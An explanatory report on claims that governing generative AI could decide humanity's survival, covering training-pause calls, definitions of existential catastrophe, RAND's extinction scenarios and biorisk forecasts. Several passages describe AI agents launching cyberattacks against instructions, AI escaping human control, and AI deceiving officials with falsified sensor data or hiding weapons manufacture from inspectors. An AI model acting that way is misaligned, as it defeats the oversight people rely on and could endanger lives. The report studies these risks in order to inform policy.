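# Could the governance of generative AI decide whether humanity survives?

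## The claim to be judged, who makes it and the terms it uses

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound, video or code. It includes the language models behind chatbots and, more recently, agents, which are language models that run programs, search the web and carry out long tasks through software tools. Many scientists, company heads and campaigners say that how society handles this technology could determine whether humanity survives. As of December 2026, the most prominent form of that claim is a call for governments to stop the training of new models. During training, developers feed a model data so that it learns.

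On the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, Jaan Tallinn called for a pause in AI training, which the BBC reported on Saturday 5 December. Tallinn co-founded Skype and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he is an investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026), he wants governments to halt training temporarily while people keep using existing models and researchers develop stronger safeguards. His reason is that AI systems increasingly help to build more advanced ones, and he thinks this could outpace human oversight. He did see some progress, such as the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction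 due to AI*.

Tallinn's forecast of human extinction depends on a condition that some quotations leave out. According to The Brussels Times, he was asked what could happen if nobody does anything to stop AI from escaping human control, and he said he expected extinction within a few years. Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* opens with the same condition but later quotes "I expect human extinction in the next few years" without it, and a reader who saw only that line would take it for an unconditional prediction. The subheading of The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026) says "the next five years", a figure that appears in none of the quotations below it. Tallinn was describing a future in which governments fail to act, and he gave no odds that they will fail.

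Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI, backed him. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Bengio wants companies to stop training the most advanced models until safer rules and technical checks exist, and that he thinks only about six months may remain to restrain the riskiest work. The site notes that this is his own assessment, not an official forecast. His remarks seem to come from a Daily Mail story, which HeadTopics condenses in *Jaan Tallinn Warns of Imminent AI Extinction Risk*, so the BBC interview probably doesn't contain his exact words.

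The reports also differ on which models the halt would cover. The Express Tribune reports that Tallinn wants to stop "new models", with no lower limit, while Fakti.bg reports that he means only the most advanced ones. A law using the first wording would cover even a university's small translation model, while one using the second might bind fewer than a dozen companies.

Bengio had made a fuller case in September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks contrary to their instructions, and that the agents' makers admit to catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution.

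By then the argument had spread well beyond the people who usually have it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment science (making AI systems pursue what people intend), backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, then called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate".

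These are judgements by people who know the systems well, not measurements. Fortune (2026) also reports a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter shows how far unease has spread inside the industry, but a person can want such tools without believing that AI could cause human extinction, so signing it should not be counted as support for the larger claim.

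### What the statements of 2023 and 2025 assert

Two earlier texts stand behind the call of December 2026, and people often cite them as if they said the same thing.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the first, a single sentence, in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction, does not explain how it would happen, and proposes no measures to prevent it. An executive who opposed every AI bill then before a parliament could have signed it in good faith, which helps explain why rivals and critics signed the same statement.

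The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised the second in October 2025. It concerns superintelligence, AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* counted over 1,500 signatories at the time of writing, among them Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. They asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Extinction comes last in their list of concerns, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security, and they call it "potential". The demand is much firmer than the 2023 one, but it leaves open who would decide that a consensus exists, who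 would enforce the ban and when a system under development would count as superintelligence.

In the 2023 text the concern was AI in general, in the 2025 text it was a kind of system that nobody had yet built, and in the December 2026 text it was the training that companies carry out now. Neither of the two statements contains the claim that present misuse of generative AI, such as fraud, fake images or help with malicious code, leads towards extinction. An advocate who cites the signatures in support of that claim has added a step and has to defend it separately.

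The three calls are connected, so they should not be treated as the same alarm raised by three separate bodies. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile from an AI conference in Singapore, lists him as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a board member of the Center for AI Safety. Bengio signed both statements and supports the halt. The thousands of other signatories still made up their own minds.

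### Existential catastrophe and existential risk factors

The usual definition of "survives" comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a lasting dystopia as such catastrophes.

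In this report, an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or lasting oppression from which humanity could not recover. Even a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would fall outside this definition if the survivors rebuilt. The definition does include a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even though people would still be alive under it. The probability of existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction. Hubinger's figure is for extinction. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Fortune cites, asked about extinction "or similarly severe outcomes".

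Ord has a second term that matters more for generative AI than it may seem to at first. An existential risk factor is a condition that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to prevent. His example is war between great powers. Such a war might well leave humanity able to recover. But states that fight, or expect to fight, build deadlier weapons, take chances with new technology and stop cooperating against common dangers. To size a factor, Ord compares two totals:

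contribution of the factor = P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe if the factor were reduced to its minimum)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the total risk to humanity's survival this century is 10%, and that it would be 8% if great-power war were impossible. The possibility of such a war then adds two percentage points, even if the war itself would not directly end humanity. AI could also affect the risk indirectly, and asking only whether a chatbot can kill everyone leaves out this possibility.

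A decisive path leads to existential catastrophe through one abrupt event, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. On an accumulative path, smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes unrecoverable collapse.

### Misuse, accident and structural risk

A common way of sorting the harms comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. It starts from the two categories that most people already use, misuse and accidents. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In an accident, the system causes harm that nobody intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot stop or correct.

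Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and to the person or system that took it. They added a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises because AI changes the conditions in which people and states act, even when no one misuses it and no system fails. For example, better AI analysis of sensor data could let one nuclear power locate another's hidden missiles. Even if the analysts misused nothing and the software worked as designed, the second state would have a reason to fire its missiles early in a crisis, since it might lose them if it waited.

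Sorting matters because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer can add safeguards, which are measures that make harmful use of a system harder. The relevant measure of risk is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what they could do with other available means. A recipe that the system repeats from a library book gives little uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. These safeguards do nothing about the missile example, where the remedy is agreements between states or resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it.

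Some cases fall into more than one category. In an October 2025 interview, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *A ‘Godfather of AI’ Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, the Wall Street Journal asked Bengio how chatbots that deceive people could lead to extinction. He answered that a machine with its own goals could get things done through people, for example by helping a terrorist build a virus. That case would involve both misuse by the terrorist and loss of control over the machine. Separate counts of "AI misuse risks" and "loss of control risks" might both include it, so adding them could count it twice.

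### What "ethical governance" covers

Governance here means the laws, treaties, standards, company policies and professional norms that steer how people build and use AI. There is no agreement on how much of this counts as "ethical governance". In its least binding form, it consists of principles, such as that a system should treat groups of people fairly, that companies should ask for consent before using someone's data or likeness, and that a human should answer for important decisions. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary guidelines for human-centred AI that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to. According to HeadTopics, the guidelines grew out of a summit that King Charles III convened in September 2026.

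Company policy can go further while remaining voluntary. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes both steps.

Governance can also mean binding law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sketched one version in an essay of the same day, which Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to assess the risks even of models they use only internally, and auditors would check them. Above certain levels of capability, an authority could stop training or release if safety assurances were missing, without first having to identify an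 imminent danger. Treaties would go further still. In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that AI needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls.

The definition of "ethical governance" can settle the argument before anyone looks at the evidence. If it means rules on bias and consent, the claim that it decides humanity's survival looks weak, because a model can treat every job applicant fairly and still help someone make a pathogen. If it means every human decision about how to build and use AI, the claim is almost true by definition, because some such decision precedes anything AI might do to humanity. Speakers switch between the two meanings, often without noticing. The simplest safeguard is to replace "governance" with a specific measure, such as a duty to let outside auditors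 test a model before release, and check whether the claim still seems true.

### The three questions

The claim packs several judgements into one sentence. The following division is this reference's own.

1. Is there a path from present misuse of generative AI to existential catastrophe?
2. Is that path likely enough to matter?
3. Does governance change the likelihood much?

Each question calls for different evidence. The first is about mechanism, and a path is ruled out if any step in it is impossible. The second needs a probability and a threshold, and people who agree on one can disagree on the other. Bengio sets his threshold very low. The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns again* quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of an event like extinction is unacceptable. Anyone who shares that standard and answers yes to the first question will soon answer yes to the second. A funder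 choosing between several such dangers will want to know more. The third question compares the future with a given measure to the future without it, so evidence about the danger alone cannot answer it.

A virologist might accept the first proposition because she thinks a language model could help a skilled group make a pathogen capable of ending civilisation. She might still reject the third, because she knows that some developers publish their models for anyone to download and believes that capable copies are already on thousands of private computers, where no law can recall them. She would put her money into vaccines and clean indoor air, and she could vote against an AI bill without contradicting herself, even though its sponsors share her fear.

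A person could also reject the path in the first question and still want a halt, since Tallinn worries mainly about systems that escape control, whether or not a criminal is using them.

Of the main camps, one wants a binding international halt to AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want limits and common rules while development continues, and Anthropic's Amodei considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, Portfolio reports. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, believes people can keep control through appropriate rules, according to Fakti.bg. Some researchers consider loss of control the main danger and misuse a lesser one, while others expect the worst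 damage to build up from smaller harms. Campaigners against fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes want to deal first with the harm AI already does. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect it to spread slowly enough for existing institutions to cope. Some critics, mentioned in *Jaan Tallinn* from the Estonian broadcaster ERR, see the industry's appeals for regulation as an attempt by the largest developers to secure their lead over competitors.

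## Deciding how bad an outcome must be to threaten survival

Laws, forecasts and research on AI use the word "catastrophe" for events that differ in size by a factor of millions. A California law applies it to an incident that seriously injures 51 people. A forecasting tournament reserved it for events that kill a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people today. Neither event would necessarily threaten human survival.

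### The thresholds in use

California's statute, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California Assembly adds that the harm must arise from a single incident. A model that helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal a total of more than $1 billion would probably fall outside the definition.

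The law also limits which types of incident count. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and a model that evades its developer's control. The law excludes risks from information that is already public. Legislators chose the figure of 50, and an earlier draft analysed by the California Assembly set it at 100. The threshold marks the point at which the state wants developers to plan for a danger and doesn't indicate whether civilisation could survive it.

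Forecasts about AI and biological weapons often use a threshold of more than 100,000 deaths from a human-caused epidemic, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2025. Such an epidemic would be terrible, but societies kept working through the Covid-19 pandemic, which the World Health Organization estimates led to nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set a higher threshold in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They wrote that an event causing ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would count as a global catastrophe and one causing 10,000 deaths would not, but they left the range between vague. Berlinski, in *The Apocalyptic Magisterium*, gives the larger figures as their definition, which is more exact than what the book says.

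The highest numerical thresholds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about dangers up to 2100. The institute's research director explains the questions in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The tournament's written rules defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would mean the death of more than 99.9999% of the 8.2 billion people now alive.

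The forecasts differed greatly between these two thresholds. Counting all causes, experts put the chance of a catastrophe (the loss of a tenth of humanity) by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters said 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times theirs for extinction, so much of their disagreement seems to be about what would happen after a catastrophe had begun. Karger warns that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of such rare events, so all four figures may be too high or too low.

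No specific death toll makes a collapse unrecoverable, because humanity could recover from one disaster but not from another that killed the same number of people.

| Threshold | What counts | Past events of that size |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Many industrial accidents and terrorist attacks |
| Biological risk forecasts | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza killed far more, whatever their origin |
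| Bostrom and Ćirković's global catastrophe | Roughly ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage | Both world wars, the 1918 influenza, Covid-19 |
| Tournament catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years | None since 1900; the Second World War killed about 3% |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Survivors never rebuild, whatever the death toll | None worldwide |
| Tournament extinction | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | None in recorded history |

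Only the last two rows meet the definition of existential catastrophe used here. Permanent oppression also meets it, though a death toll can't measure it. An event in any higher row could still be an existential risk factor if it left the world less able to withstand the next danger.

### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American think tank RAND in May 2025, tested whether AI could cross the last of these thresholds. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by finding one. A scenario in which society merely collapsed would not count. The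 team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to.

The RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale interference with the climate). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the results at length, although RAND calls its method scenario-based analysis, not wargaming.

The team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear launch. A government could build AI into its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people making those decisions with propaganda or falsified sensor data, or it could break into the control systems. The researchers found no plausible way for any of this to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too scattered. The fires would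 put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Vermeer still calls such a war "cataclysmic".

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. To cause extinction, the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off. It would need human helpers or capable robots to do this, while the power stations and data centres that keep it running were losing their staff. The researchers could not rule out extinction in this scenario or determine whether it was likely.

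The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles, but industry can make other gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat", but says it is unclear what AI would contribute beyond organising the manufacture and hiding it from inspectors.

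Across the three scenarios, Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, and that none of these extinctions could happen by accident.

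The requirement of an objective is easier to meet in cases of misuse, because people who wanted everyone dead could give an AI that aim. RAND's wording allows for this, since it refers to "an actor" who would have to seek extinction. Few groups in history have wanted that, which is one reason to think the risk is small, but the evidence for their rarity comes from research on terrorism rather than software.

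*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected that an advanced AI would not be limited to the RAND study's three methods, which researchers had already thought of. It also argued that RAND measured the wrong thing, because whoever seizes power seldom needs to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then kill the survivors over any length of time.

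The point about control is sound, and it shows that a test of killing power alone can miss a route to extinction. The Rotterdam example supports only part of the argument, because it shows how easily a conqueror can win control but not whether a conqueror could keep it forever. The Netherlands was free again five years later because other countries were still fighting. In the discussion under the Observatory's article, one reader defended RAND by saying it had deliberately limited its scope to techniques that could kill everyone. With that limit, the study can't settle how likely extinction is, and it hardly addresses a collapse that survivors could never reverse.

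### Whether survivors would recover

People who doubt that AI threatens survival often argue that humanity would recover from a disaster. Humans live on every continent, on remote islands and in the Arctic, so a disaster that reaches one place may miss another. Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, such as books, tools, refined metal and the knowledge that vaccines and electricity are possible.

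History gives the argument some support. In *The Precipice*, Ord points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century without bringing down European civilisation. The world's population also kept growing through the twentieth century despite two world wars and the influenza of 1918. A death toll of 10% therefore seems unlikely to end civilisation by itself.

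Past disasters are weaker evidence about several shocks at once. The 1918 influenza arrived during a world war, but neither killed close to a tenth of humanity. The closest precedent is probably the Americas after 1492, where disease, conquest and forced labour struck together and, by some estimates, nine-tenths of the inhabitants died within little more than a century. Their descendants survive today, though the Aztec and Inca states fell. That disaster was still regional, and nobody has seen what would happen if every region suffered such losses together and none could send food, medicine or engineers to another.

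RAND's team raised a version of this objection against its own findings. A pathogen might not have to remain more than 99% lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the initial event. Modern societies may also be more fragile in one respect, because their cities depend on electricity and long supply chains, whereas most people in the fourteenth century grew food near where they lived.

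Another reply is that our survival may be poor evidence that disasters that kill everyone are rare. Suppose such a disaster strikes half of a thousand inhabited planets. Historians on the other 500 would find no such disaster in their own planet's past. They would also find none if it had struck 900 planets, or only ten. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this effect can lead researchers to underestimate the rate of disasters that would have left nobody to study them.

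Philosophers disagree about how much this effect matters. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it does not bias estimates in the way its proponents claim. One reason to agree with him is that survival is more likely where the danger is low, so being alive seems to be at least some evidence of low danger. The effect also cannot hide disasters that left many survivors. If events that killed half of humanity had been common, written history would contain several, but it contains none.

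Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall put a number on the record of survival in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a probability *p* of ending the species in any given year, the chance of surviving that long would be:

(1 − *p*)^200,000

If *p* is one in 14,000, the result is less than one in a million. The true annual risk from nature is therefore almost certainly lower, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think survivorship bias is unlikely to change that. But they offer no such assurance about dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear and biological weapons, since having survived natural risks can't show whether humanity would survive these.

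The argument from recovery is strong against the idea that any very large disaster would end humanity, but much weaker when applied to new weapons or to deliberate, repeated attacks that pursue the survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 research review, similarly concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

### Why permanent oppression counts, and who objects

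Bostrom and Ord put a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow in the same category as extinction, even if billions of people were alive under it. They think extinction is uniquely bad because it ends every future that humanity might have had and allows no second attempt. Such a tyranny would close off most of those futures too.

A tyranny would have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. A brutal government that lasted fifty years and then fell would be a disaster for those who lived under it, but not an existential catastrophe. Past tyrannies ended when a ruler died, subjects rebelled or a rival state won a war. A worldwide regime would have no rival state, and it might use AI to remove some of the other weaknesses, by watching everyone and replacing the soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.

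American law does not count oppression as an existential risk. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess such dangers. RAND's report for that assessment (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) uses "existential risk" only for human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" for events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. American officials are therefore likely to misunderstand an adviser who cites Ord's probability of existential risk without explaining that he defines the term differently.

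Others object to the vagueness of the wider category. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes his title from a phrase by the researcher Samuel Marks and asks what could be similarly bad. He uses a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is the value of what people stand to lose. Benthall can specify this for extinction as all the human life that would otherwise exist until the Sun burns out, but he has no equivalent for the words in brackets. He objects to imprecision in general, and a definition such as Ord's partly answers that objection.

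Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a more basic criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that the most influential approach to existential risk builds in moral values that most people do not share. Whether a permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction depends on how much weight someone gives to people who don't yet exist, and on whether lives under that tyranny would be worth living. Two well-informed people can disagree about this even if they agree on all the facts about AI. Another difficulty is practical, because nobody living in the first century of a tyranny could verify that it would last for ever.

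Leaving out oppression is also a problem, because some protections against extinction could help cause it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes a case in which governments introduce surveillance they need against people with dangerous AI, then extend it to other purposes. A funder who considers only extinction would count the benefit of that surveillance but not the danger. It therefore makes sense to keep permanent oppression in the definition but report its probability separately, so that readers who reject the category can remove it.

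### Evidence for one threshold, conclusions about another

The most common mistake with these thresholds is to give evidence for one and draw a conclusion about a higher one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) comes close to this. It asks "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and answers that experts worry about "two broad paths to catastrophe", in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. One of its examples is that AI could make it easier to create biological, chemical or other weapons, but that could describe an attack that kills a few dozen people rather than everyone.

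AI may well be able to help terrorists make a chemical weapon, but that wouldn't show that it could end humanity. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. If a frontier model had given the sect expert help, the attack would have passed SB 53's threshold on injuries alone. But sarin doesn't spread from one person to the next. Someone arguing that AI could cause extinction this way would need separate evidence that it could help terrorists make a weapon that does, that the weapon could kill nearly everyone it reached, and that it could reach people who had isolated themselves.

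The case for safeguards often doesn't depend on the claim about extinction. For example, a legislator can support safeguards against a pandemic that would kill millions without believing that it would kill everyone.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that AI in nuclear command is nothing to worry about because RAND found no plausible route from nuclear war to extinction. That finding concerns only extinction, the highest threshold, and a war that killed half of humanity would be consistent with it.

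Forecasts are easy to misquote in the same way. In a later project that Karger describes in the interview with Rodriguez, sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. They gave a 30% chance to a wider group of bad outcomes within the next 1,000 years, which included extinction but also cases in which AI led to the loss of at least half the population and a large fall in wellbeing. Reporting that even sceptics see a 30% risk of extinction would misstate the outcome and omit the time frame.

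## Checking the path through biological weapons

Engineered disease is the misuse of generative AI that comes closest to deciding whether humanity survives. An infection spreads without further help from whoever released it, and RAND's team could not rule out extinction by this route, though even a very large epidemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Researchers have concentrated on an earlier step, whether a person could use a chatbot to cause an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people.

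### The links between a chatbot and an epidemic

An attack has to pass through several stages before it becomes an epidemic, and failure at any of them stops it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses a published chain that runs from a malicious or misguided intention, through an idea and a genome held as data, to a living organism that someone disperses. The version below divides the chain a little differently, to separate what a language model could affect from what it probably couldn't.

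| Link | What has to happen | What a language model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone wants to cause mass death through disease | Little, though it could encourage a person already inclined that way |
| Knowledge | They learn which organisms are dangerous and what the work involves | A great deal, since explaining things is what these models do best |
| Materials | They obtain genetic material and equipment | Some planning help, but suppliers still choose whom to serve |
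| Laboratory skill | They carry out delicate work for weeks without a teacher | Advice when something goes wrong, but no practised hands |
| Release | They expose other people before anyone stops them | Some planning help |
| Spread | The disease passes between people faster than it dies out | Very little for a known organism; specialised biological design tools may matter more |
| Failed response | Doctors, vaccines and quarantine do not contain it | Help for defenders as well as attackers |

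The chance of an epidemic from an attack in a given year is roughly a product:

P(epidemic) ≈ N × k × m × s × r × t × f

*N* is the number of people or groups who seriously try, which covers intent. Each of the other letters is the chance of getting through one of the remaining six links in the table, for someone who has passed the earlier ones. The product works as an approximation when it is small.

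Suppose, with invented figures, that five groups try each year. Half learn enough, 30% of those obtain materials, 5% of those succeed in the laboratory, 30% of those manage a release, 20% of the releases begin to spread, and half of those outbreaks escape control. The annual risk is then about 0.1%. A model that taught every group enough would raise *k*, the share that learn enough, from 50% to 100% and double the risk, but further knowledge would add nothing. A model that raised laboratory success from 5% to 25% would multiply the risk by five. Much of the dispute about AI and biology is over which case is closer to the truth.

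In practice, the steps to a biological attack are not independent, because someone with years of training can complete several of them. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an American government laboratory, who already had the knowledge, materials and skill. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and the attack infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed before it turned to sarin.

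Peppin and colleagues cite some estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. If one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, a group of that size would probably include no one who did, while a group of 30 million would include about 30. This is why so much research is about whether a language model can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

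### What experts forecast in 2025

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Each participant estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen levels of AI ability, assuming AI had reached that level by early 2026.

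| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI does so, but with model safeguards and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year corresponds to one such epidemic in about 330 years, and 1.5% to one in about 67, so even the lower risk adds up over several decades. In a memo on the study, the Forecasting Research Institute says the superforecasters gave similar results. According to the memo, the 0.4% figure depends on governments in the major economies requiring DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers. It also depends on the leading models being proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

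The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Most participants thought no model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. The researchers worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well human teams did, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in April 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

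The conditional forecast does not show that the risk had already risen to 1.5%. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s will probably imagine it alongside everything else AI might do by then. If the result comes early because the test was easier than it looked, AI may not have those other abilities yet.

A later survey supports this caution. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters after August 2025, when o3's score was already public. The median risk estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two surveys had different panels, and there is no way to tell how many respondents had o3 in mind. The forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of respondents giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more, so the median is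 best quoted with that range.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches numbers of the same order with a model based on historical cases, expert judgement and comparable events. It considers an AI that lets an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that significantly helps participants in a study plan attacks. In that case, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI puts the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that the average epidemic would kill roughly two million people, or about one in 4,000 worldwide.

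### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when beginners take a model's advice into a laboratory, which none of these forecasts measured. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

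For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus in gene therapy, and it is not known to cause disease. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

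The trial's main measure was how many participants completed all three tasks in the core sequence. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result.

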